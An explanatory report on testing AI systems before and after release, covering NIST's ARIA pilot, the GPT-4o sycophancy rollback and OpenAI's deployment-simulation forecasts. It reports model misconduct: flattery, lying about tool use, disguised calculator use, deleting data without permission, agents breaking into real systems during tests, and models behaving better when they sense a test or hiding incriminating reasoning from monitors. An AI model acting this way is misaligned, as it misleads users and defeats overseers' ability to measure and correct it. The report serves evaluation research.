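The field test is the first stage to involve ordinary users, who try to get something done with the system. They may misread a correct answer or decide not to act on it. This is one reason NIST gives for not relying on model testing alone, which "cannot account for what humans expect from" the technology (quoted in Mondaq's *NIST Invites AI Developers To Submit Models For Risk Assessment Testing*). The organisers have to recruit participants, obtain approval for research on human subjects and collect the participants' opinions afterwards. Participants usually work on assigned tasks, so a field test still lacks the mix of requests that the product will receive.

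In a shadow test, the developer sends live requests to both the current system and the new one, but users see only the current system's replies. The requests include ones that nobody would have thought to include in a test, and they arrive in their real proportions. But each user's next message responds to the current system, so the developer can't see how the user would have reacted to the new one. The developer also pays to answer every request twice and has to protect the private conversations it copies. If the new system has tools, the developer must stop it from acting, or it might book the same flight a second time. Replaying recorded conversations gives similar information without live traffic.

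Only a release to a small share of users shows how people respond to the new system's replies. It also gives the developer far more conversations than a field test. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the new model. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will then happen about ten times a day. These failures affect real people, and the developer can learn from them only if it detects them.

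Some evaluators would change this order. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar recommend starting with red teaming, which generates ideas about where a system might fail, and using benchmarks later, once it is clear what to measure and why. This makes sense for a new product, whose developer doesn't yet know what to include in an automated test. The developer of a chatbot's tenth version already has a list of old failures, and testing for those first avoids wasting red teamers' time on a model that a script could have rejected.

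### NIST's ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot of a NIST programme of the same name, in which NIST tried several of these methods on the same products. Five organisations submitted seven applications, and NIST used three "testing levels": model testing with scripted prompts, red teaming, and field testing.

The pilot had three scenarios, each standing in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, and the spoilers represented private or dangerous information. Meal Planner, where it had to respect a person's diet and preferences, represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. Pathfinder, where it had to give accurate travel information, represented the risk of confident falsehoods.

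*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that stand-ins for real risks let NIST repeat a test and compare systems under the same conditions. NIST still has to establish how well the stand-ins represent those risks. For example, an application that conceals the end of *Friends* may not protect a patient's records, particularly if its developer trained it differently for the two tasks.

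For each scenario, NIST defined what the application was allowed to reveal and what it had to withhold. An application violated these guardrails if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so one that refused every question about television would also violate them.

NIST (2025) used only 16 scripted prompts, which are listed in its appendices. All five Pathfinder prompts concern one trip from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore. Seven of the eight Meal Planner prompts ask for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. Red teamers were told to break the guardrails and then reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort they needed. Field testers planned their own meals and trips and chose which series to ask about. Afterwards they rated the application and said how likely they were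 to cook the meal or take the trip.

Seven trained annotators then labelled 508 dialogues. They judged whether the application had violated a guardrail, how useful and relevant its answers were, how the conversation had developed, and whether the application came across as confident or persuasive. According to Schwartz and colleagues, annotators had to pass a test before starting, and several labelled each dialogue. NIST didn't tell them which level a dialogue came from, although an attack is often easy to recognise.

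Annotators found guardrail violations hard to judge, even with reference material. Of 741 answers on whether a violation occurred, 185 were yes, 445 were no, and 111 (15%) were "unable to determine". Violations made up 29% of the definite answers, but 18% (49 of 267) in the results that NIST calls calibrated. Neither figure shows how common violations are in ordinary use, because some dialogues came from red teamers who were trying to cause them.

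NIST combined the labels and ratings in a measurement tree, a branching diagram in which each point summarises the points below it. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain the mathematics in *Branching Out* and give results for three of the applications. They converted every label and rating to a scale from 0 to 10. A higher score means more risk to validity and reliability, which is roughly the risk that the application doesn't do its job properly and consistently.

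For the Meal Planner application, annotators' labels of the scripted dialogues gave scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95 on five questions. The mean is 6.30, which became the score for model testing. For field testing, the tree took the mean of the annotators' score (3.56) and the testers' own score (2.03, a median of their answers), which is 2.80. The overall score was the highest of the three levels:

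| Testing level | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Scores can't be compared across columns because each column covers a different application and task, but the highest score came from a different level in each. A developer that ran only scripted tests would have worried about the meal planner and seen little wrong with the travel planner. NIST used the maximum across levels as the overall score. If it had averaged them, the meal planner would have scored 4.16 instead of 6.30. Using the maximum prevents good results from masking a bad one, but it also means that one small and possibly unrepresentative test can determine the overall score.

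That may have happened with the meal planner. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between its scripted tests and its field test. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may struggle with single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask a meal planner. The third is plausible because the script was about one barbecue, but the pilot can't distinguish among the three. They also warn that the high scores come from small samples.

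Field testers gave the TV Spoilers application the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, but a score of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. That score corresponds to the midpoint of the questionnaire's seven-point scale, so the typical tester was lukewarm. Annotators who read the field-test dialogues gave the guardrails a worse score, 3.26 for violations, but they also counted permitted information that the application had withheld, while the questionnaire asked only about spoilers. Also, a person who hasn't watched a series can't always tell that an answer has spoiled it.

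The pilot shows how different methods can disagree, but it was too small to measure failure rates. Greenberg and colleagues report 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Even if all 19 field testers had used the same application once without a failure, the application's true failure rate could have been almost 15%, by the same calculation as for the clinic's dosage questions. Greenberg and colleagues don't use the scores to rank models, because the trees don't yet account for uncertainty. NIST also sets no passing score, so a developer that uses the method has to choose its own.

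In the pilot it ran, NIST also left some scoping until late, matching its questions to the concept it wanted to measure only after testing was over. NIST plans to do this while designing future evaluations, which would reveal a missing question while there is still time to ask it. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, a guide that outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an application. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, from August 2026, also helps organisations design tests around their own systems' risks and aims. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026), the framework has four stages.

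### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can go through most of the usual stages and still release a bad model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

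OpenAI's offline tests, which it ran without users, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it.

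OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few experts' unease. It released the update because of positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial had the most realistic inputs of any stage because real people brought their own requests. It failed to catch the model's flattery because of what OpenAI measured. People often enjoy flattery, so it can raise a model's approval. The update's training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward, and OpenAI's user trials look at the same ratings. The trial was therefore partly checking whether the model had learned to get good ratings, which it could do without giving good advice.

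OpenAI also reported that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the problem. Testing each change alone can't rule out problems caused by the combination, so the final version needs its own tests.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback. The case is good evidence that an update can get favourable ratings despite a serious failure. It is weaker evidence for trusting experts' impressions, because OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding in advance how to respond if expert testers object. For example,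 it could plan to delay the release until someone has built a test for the suspected problem.

### When a model has no single product

Chowdhury and Kumar argue that evaluation should become a form of product testing. They want evaluators to work with product and engineering teams on specific user tasks, before and after release, and to adjust the tests to the risk the product's owner can accept. They model this on user experience research, which has developed different methods for different stages of a product's life. They blame the disappointing results of many corporate AI projects partly on the industry's reliance on benchmarks, and cite the coding agent Devin, which did well on a benchmark of software tasks but performed unevenly in hands-on trials.

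Two or three disappointing systems are too few to support Chowdhury and Kumar's claim that such failures are the norm, and both of them lead organisations that carry out evaluations. Their practical advice is more convincing. A company that uses a model to process insurance claims can list the steps, collect typical claims, and decide how many errors it can tolerate at each step, none of which it could learn from a general benchmark.

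The developer of a general-purpose model may sell it to an insurer, a school and a games company, and can't list every product that customers will build. It can test its own chatbot thoroughly, but those results may not apply to a product with different instructions, tools and users.

Whoever builds or buys the product therefore has to do part of the testing. American federal agencies are moving toward this. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will help the General Services Administration with "hands-on testing within real federal workflows". The GSA runs a platform where agencies can try out models. But a buyer that finds a fault can't easily retrain the model, and thousands of buyers would repeat much of the same work. A developer can reduce this duplication by testing a few typical products and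 publishing the test conditions along with the results.

European law treats products and general-purpose models differently too. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must consider the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Before putting a system on the market, they must test it against metrics and thresholds that they set beforehand to suit its purpose. Their test data must be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting where people will use the system.

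These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Act permits tests in real-world conditions but doesn't require them. A provider that runs one outside an official test programme generally needs an approved plan and the participants' informed consent, and must normally finish within six months.

For general-purpose models, the Act places its main testing duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These developers must evaluate their models and carry out adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, also requires signatories to match the expected context of use in their tests, for example by giving the model equivalent tools and supporting software. They base this context on the products they plan for the model and on known uses of similar models. This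 partly answers the objection that a general-purpose model has no single product, since a developer can still test it in several likely ones. But the code's safety chapter deals with severe risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so a developer could follow it without finding out how often ordinary users get a wrong answer.

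## How well does replaying past conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

A developer that already runs a chatbot can use people's conversations with its previous model as a large supply of realistic test inputs. In deployment simulation, the developer has the candidate model reply to these conversations, counts the failures in its replies, and uses the counts to forecast how often users will meet each failure after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on several of OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They could check the forecasts' accuracy by counting the failures again after each model's release.

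### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone asks the current model for a cover letter, gets a draft, and asks for a shorter one. The developer picks one of this person's messages at random, say the request for a shorter letter, and removes everything after it. The remaining conversation, which ends with that message, is called a prefix. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so common and rare requests appear in the sample in roughly the same proportions as in real use.

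The candidate model then writes its own reply to the prefix, in conditions as close to the real product's as the developer can make them. The prefix still contains the old model's first draft of the letter, so the candidate takes over a conversation it might have handled differently from the start. It writes only one reply, since nobody knows what the person would have said next. Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That may not hold for models that work alone for long periods. After incidents with such a model, OpenAI wrote that a useful evaluation should match real use in the length of the work as well as the mix of tasks.

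Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for untracked kinds of failure, and the developer adds any that the audit finds to its list. For each failure on the list, the developer chooses a grader, which is a model or person that labels whether each reply shows the failure. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions for each failure. A failure's prevalence is the share of replies that show it, and its prevalence among the simulated replies is the forecast.

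After the release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model, because changing the graders could itself create a difference between forecast and outcome. The developer checks whether its list of failures missed any important kind, whether it correctly predicted which known failures would become more or less common, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

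However, this comparison can't reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags one ordinary reply in 10,000, it adds about 10 failures per 100,000 replies to both the forecast and the observed rate. For five of the 20 failures that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4, the observed rate was below 10 per 100,000. A forecast can therefore predict the graders' labels well and still misstate how often the model fails. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

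### Whose conversations are in the sample?

Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded employees' conversations, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history), and conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. They also excluded data from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They studied only the "Thinking" version of each model, which reasons at length before it replies.

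These exclusions weaken the claim that the method ensures coverage. Williams and colleagues argue that with a representative sample, coverage requires only simulating enough conversations and using an audit sensitive enough to detect the failures. This applies only to uses that can enter the sample. The sample may include part of a contract pasted into the chat, but it can't include a contract attached as a file or an insurer's claims processed through the API, however many conversations are taken from the same source.

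The check after release doesn't reveal this gap either, because the researchers filtered the later conversations the same way. A forecast could match the observed rate exactly and still be badly wrong for API customers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates mostly represent the filtered traffic. For a developer that sells mainly to businesses, the same exclusions could remove most of the workload.

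### Did failures become more or less common, as predicted?

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues forecast the behaviour of the three later models, each from conversations with its predecessor. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after people had used those models for months, so GPT-5.4 was the stricter test.

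The study tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to be working in the background. All were rare in real conversations with GPT-5.4, where the graders found each kind between 2 and 322 times per 100,000 replies.

To judge the forecasts, the researchers compared them with two alternatives. The first was Challenging Prompts, a test built from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which covers nine of the 20 failures. OpenAI already reports results from this test in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The second was a forecast that each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, which anyone could make without a test.

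A developer's first question is whether a failure will become more or less common. Simulation and Challenging Prompts can be compared in 27 cases, covering nine failures in each of three releases. In 13 of these, the observed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Over all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Williams and colleagues also counted large changes across all 20 failures, and found that simulation was right 84% of the time.

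Two failures show how the methods could disagree. In each cell, the figure for GPT-5.2 comes before the figure for GPT-5.4:

| | Help with violent wrongdoing | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, per 100,000 replies | 24.9 → 15.9 | 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Simulated, per 100,000 replies | 26.2 → 15.9 | 100.3 → 92.1 |
| Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | 2.1% → 2.9% | 3.9% → 6.7% |

Simulation correctly predicted that help with violent wrongdoing would become less common, while the Challenging Prompts score wrongly indicated an increase. For sexual content, the Challenging Prompts score got the direction of change right and simulation got it wrong, although the observed change was small. As expected, the Challenging Prompts scores are far above the rates in ordinary use. For violent wrongdoing with GPT-5.4, the score is about 180 times the ordinary rate.

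Much of simulation's 12-to-7 lead over Challenging Prompts comes from extremism cases, which made up three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the score stayed at zero and couldn't predict a change, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. Without these three cases, simulation still leads by nine to seven out of ten. A test that every model passes has a real weakness, but a developer could fix this by writing harder prompts, without replaying any conversations.

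### How close were the predicted rates?

Williams and colleagues calculated a multiplicative error for each forecast by dividing the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller. An error of 2 means the forecast was either double or half the observed rate. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts. Across 60 combinations of failure and release, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

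Both figures make the method look better than it is. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

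Before they saw GPT-5.4's results, the researchers had registered the prediction that simulation would beat the no-change assumption. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast is a prevalence of p and the graders flag K replies out of N, then

**score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N**

A lower score is better, and on average a forecaster does best by giving the true rate. Simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study gives no support to the registered prediction. This scoring gives most weight to common failures and large misses, and three failures largely decided the result:

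| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best evidence for the method. This failure became three times as common, and simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, while assuming no change necessarily missed the rise. But simulation did worse than the no-change assumption on fabricated facts, which slightly more than cancelled out its advantage on lying about tools, and it also did worse on calculator hacking.

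Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better against the no-change assumption when failure rates changed more. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. They suggest that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's and that the simulation had a fixed bias, which matters most when there is little change to detect. OpenAI reasonably calls the large changes the most important ones to estimate correctly, but the comparison favours simulation because selecting the failures that changed guarantees that the no-change assumption will do badly on them. The developer also can't identify those failures until after the release.

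Eight of the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In five of the eight, the rate moved in the predicted direction. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted a large fall, but the failure became more common. Replies that encourage emotional dependence on the model also rose, from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, when the forecast was 10.6. Eight cases are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give more reason to doubt a predicted improvement than a predicted deterioration.

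### Forecasts that changed after the release

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. Anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 could therefore have used only the March forecasts. OpenAI's web page on the research simply calls the predictions pre-registered.

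Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers discovered two mistakes. A programming error had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. In addition, somebody had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Both mistakes had favoured simulation. Williams and colleagues report the comparisons at each point:

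| | Simulation better than no change | Simulation better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 11 of 20 failures (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 failures (p = 0.13) |
| April forecasts | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Here p is the probability that simulation would do at least this well on average if neither method were really better. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. In the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts, p is just below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues warn against calling this result confirmatory because they settled the final figures after seeing the outcomes. For the only forecasts that existed before the release, p was not below 0.05 against either rival method.

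Challenging Prompts were also a weak baseline for comparison. They measure how often a model fails on difficult prompts, and the researchers had to convert that share into a rate in ordinary use. For each type of failure, they fitted a line relating the logarithms of the two quantities, with one point for each of the three earlier models. With only three points, one unusual score can make the forecast very inaccurate. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 when the observed rate was 11.4. Almost all of simulation's overall advantage comes from non-violent wrongdoing, extremism and sexual content. The study provides stronger evidence that selected prompts are hard to convert into rates than that replaying conversations predicts those rates accurately.

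### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. Constructed tests can miss behaviour like this because a tester would have to imagine it before writing a test for it.

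When the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, so a developer using the method at the time could have known about the problem before release. Although the behaviour didn't appear in the old conversations, they included the kinds of request that brought it out in the new model. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

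For GPT-5.4, the same audit found no new kind of failure in real conversations, as the researchers had predicted. Their conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new kind of failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and one past success isn't enough to establish that.

Simulation was much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do calculator hacking. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, 21 times higher. The no-change assumption was also too low, but only by a factor of three. A manager who trusted the simulation would have thought the problem was almost solved when it was getting worse. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

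The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and the 54%, but not the 21-fold error or the comparison with no change. It also omits that the 92% comes from only 13 cases, all of them disallowed content.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. For example, the new model may run with different settings or get different results from its tools. The forecast can also be wrong because of distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs between testing and use. After a release, people may make new kinds of requests, and their conversations will contain the new model's earlier replies instead of the old model's.

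Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 in the simulation twice, once on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations and once on prefixes from its own. They could do the second run only after the release, when GPT-5.4 had conversations to replay. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

**forecast ÷ observed = (rate on new prefixes ÷ observed) × (rate on old prefixes ÷ rate on new prefixes)**

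The first factor compares the same model on the same conversations, so any difference comes from the test environment. The second compares the same model in the same environment, so any difference comes from the prefixes. The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves a failure's rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was in the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since changed it. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next month. But tools that depend on live websites or a user's files are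 harder to reproduce.

The developer can also measure environment errors before a release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model and comparing the simulated failure rates with the observed ones. If the simulation can't reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use, there is little reason to trust its forecasts for the next one.

The small effect of the prefixes is harder to generalise. GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product and came out within about seven months, so people had little reason to change what they asked for. A new model that can book travel or run unattended for a day will attract requests that no old conversation contains. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a change. They also found that failure rates varied a good deal over the life of a single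 model, and suggest taking prefixes from the most recent conversations.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with users, which would make the results misleading. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of tests that check whether models behave as intended. Replaying real conversations could reduce the problem, since the prompts come from people who wanted an answer.

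To find out, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with a range of constructed tests. The tests included competition mathematics, programming tasks, and situations that tempt a model to cheat or deceive. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from real use or from a test. Other monitors read the reasoning that the model had written before replying. One looked for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, and another for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the model. Williams and colleagues give these rates:

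| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Constructed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 recognised almost every constructed test, mainly from obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. It labelled real and simulated conversations as tests at nearly the same rate, as one would expect if it couldn't tell them apart. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

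These results are much clearer than the forecasts, but the experiment was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so all the earlier replies were in its own style. A candidate model has to continue a conversation that another model began, and might detect the switch. The last two measures also cover only the model's written reasoning, so they miss any unwritten recognition.

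A developer needs a random sample of conversations only to estimate a rate, not to avoid obvious signs of a test. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations, such as Challenging Prompts, also use prompts from real traffic and don't have those signs.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts when it releases a model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses conversations with GPT-5.5 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models in its family. For instance, OpenAI estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies will violate its harassment policy. On average, it predicts about as much disallowed content as with GPT-5.5, except for 40% more sexual content (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and roughly 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. It also predicts that the model will misrepresent completed work about 30% less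 often.

The card compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. It also reports how well the simulation reproduces GPT-5.5's observed behaviour, with a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for failures such as deception. Most of the errors for disallowed content are small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for the other failures are not.

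Some of the predicted changes may be due to chance. OpenAI treated a difference as significant if one at least as large would occur less than 10% of the time when nothing had changed, and it did not correct for testing many failures at once. About one in ten failures whose true rate stayed the same could therefore appear to have changed. The simulation also produced no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. OpenAI has since changed its simulation, but the only way to tell whether the change fixed this problem is to count cases in real conversations.

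So far, improving the simulation has made it harder to check its forecasts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also included forecasts, but the GPT-5.6 card doesn't report how accurate they were, because the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI considered a fair comparison infeasible. OpenAI promises to make such checks a priority. If a developer keeps changing its simulation before checking the forecasts, nobody may learn how accurate they are. It could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old graders and software until it has checked the forecasts made with them.

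OpenAI also simulated its employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol for coding, using another model in place of the tools. The simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored the employees' actual work and found increases of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats this exercise with 54,218 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's simulated runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is less certain that Astra behaves better, because its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% when several models did the original work. A realistic prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a more capable model will believe the situation is real.

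OpenAI checked whether this awareness explained the improvement by excluding every task on which either model's reasoning had shown it. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But both the check and the flags depend on what the models write in their reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Part of the drop could therefore come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.

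## Can the work of tool-using agents be reproduced in a test?

Replaying a conversation works best when the conversation contains everything the model needs for its next reply. An agent, which carries out a task by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, also needs whatever those tools return. Williams and colleagues note that a typical run can include hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation. To repeat such a run with a candidate model, a tester has to supply those outside things as well as the text.

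### Where the recording runs out

Suppose a programmer asked the current agent to repair a program that wouldn't start. The agent ran the program's tests, read the error and edited a file, and the agent's developer has a record of every command and result. The candidate model starts by searching the web for the latest version of a library. The current agent never made that search, so the record has no result for it. Running the search now may return a version that came out after the original job. If the candidate then edits a different file, the recorded test results no longer apply to its version of the program.

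Even small differences between agents add up. If each step had a 99% chance of matching the record, independently of the others, a 200-step run would match throughout only 13% of the time. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks reconstructed from recordings of people's work at a command line, and compared the commands that successful agents used with those in a solution taken from the recording. In the median case, only 21.4% of the commands that appeared in either the agent's solution or the recorded one appeared in both. A new version of an agent will probably match its predecessor more closely than this, but it will still make requests for which the record has no response.

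The outside world also changes. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "time travel" problem at Meta, where programmers share one very large body of code. A tester can retrieve an old version of the code, but the company's search services cover only the latest version, and compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days. The researchers therefore start from today's code and remove only the change that solved the original task. Removing it gets harder as programmers edit the same files, so the researchers have to keep replacing old tasks with recent ones.

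### The hazard of live access

A tester could avoid this reconstruction by giving the candidate real tools, which would return real search results and error messages. But Williams and colleagues point out that the candidate might then leak sensitive information or make destructive changes during a test meant to predict such harms.

AI agents have already broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. The following month, METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test.

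Cutting off all outside access makes a test safer, but it also prevents the agent from doing much of its ordinary work. An agent that can't reach a company's database can't delete anything from it, so passing the test is little evidence of how the agent would behave with access.

### Simulated tools

OpenAI uses a second model to simulate the tools' outputs. When the candidate issues a command, the second model writes what the command would probably have returned, and nothing reaches a live system. Without further information, this model would have to guess the contents of unseen files, so Williams and colleagues gave it four aids.

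If the candidate repeats a command from the original run, the simulator can return the recorded answer, and it can adapt that answer for a similar command. The record also helps the simulator reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. The simulator can also use a copy of the code as it stood during the original run, including files that the programmer hadn't yet saved to the shared version. It can run many commands on this copy and return the actual output instead of inventing it.

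The simulator can also search a database of tool calls and answers from other conversations, which shows what a particular tool's answers usually look like. Finally, it can look up information through read-only access to some network services.

Williams and colleagues tested these aids on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4. They had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each session while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. GPT-5.4 also judged the results. It read the shared beginning of a session, then the real and simulated endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Every aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

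The improvement is large, but near-parity shows only that this judge couldn't tell the endings apart on average. A stronger model or a programmer who knew the code might do better. The judge and the simulator were also the same model, so the judge may have overlooked the simulator's typical mistakes. The researchers tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds, alternately making the simulation more convincing and the judge harder to fool. This made the judge a tougher test but also fitted the simulation to that judge.

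An average near 50% can also conceal large errors in the simulation. Suppose half the sessions involve web searches and half involve only files. A judge that spotted every simulated web search but mistook the simulated ending for the real one in every file session would score exactly 50%.

A simulated tool result can be convincing but wrong. For example, a report that all tests passed may look as real as a report that one failed, but the agent will stop work after the first and continue after the second. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of test environments, distinguishes fidelity, which it defines as whether an environment works like the real one, from perceived realism. It describes a similar test, with a model as judge, as a measure of perceived realism.

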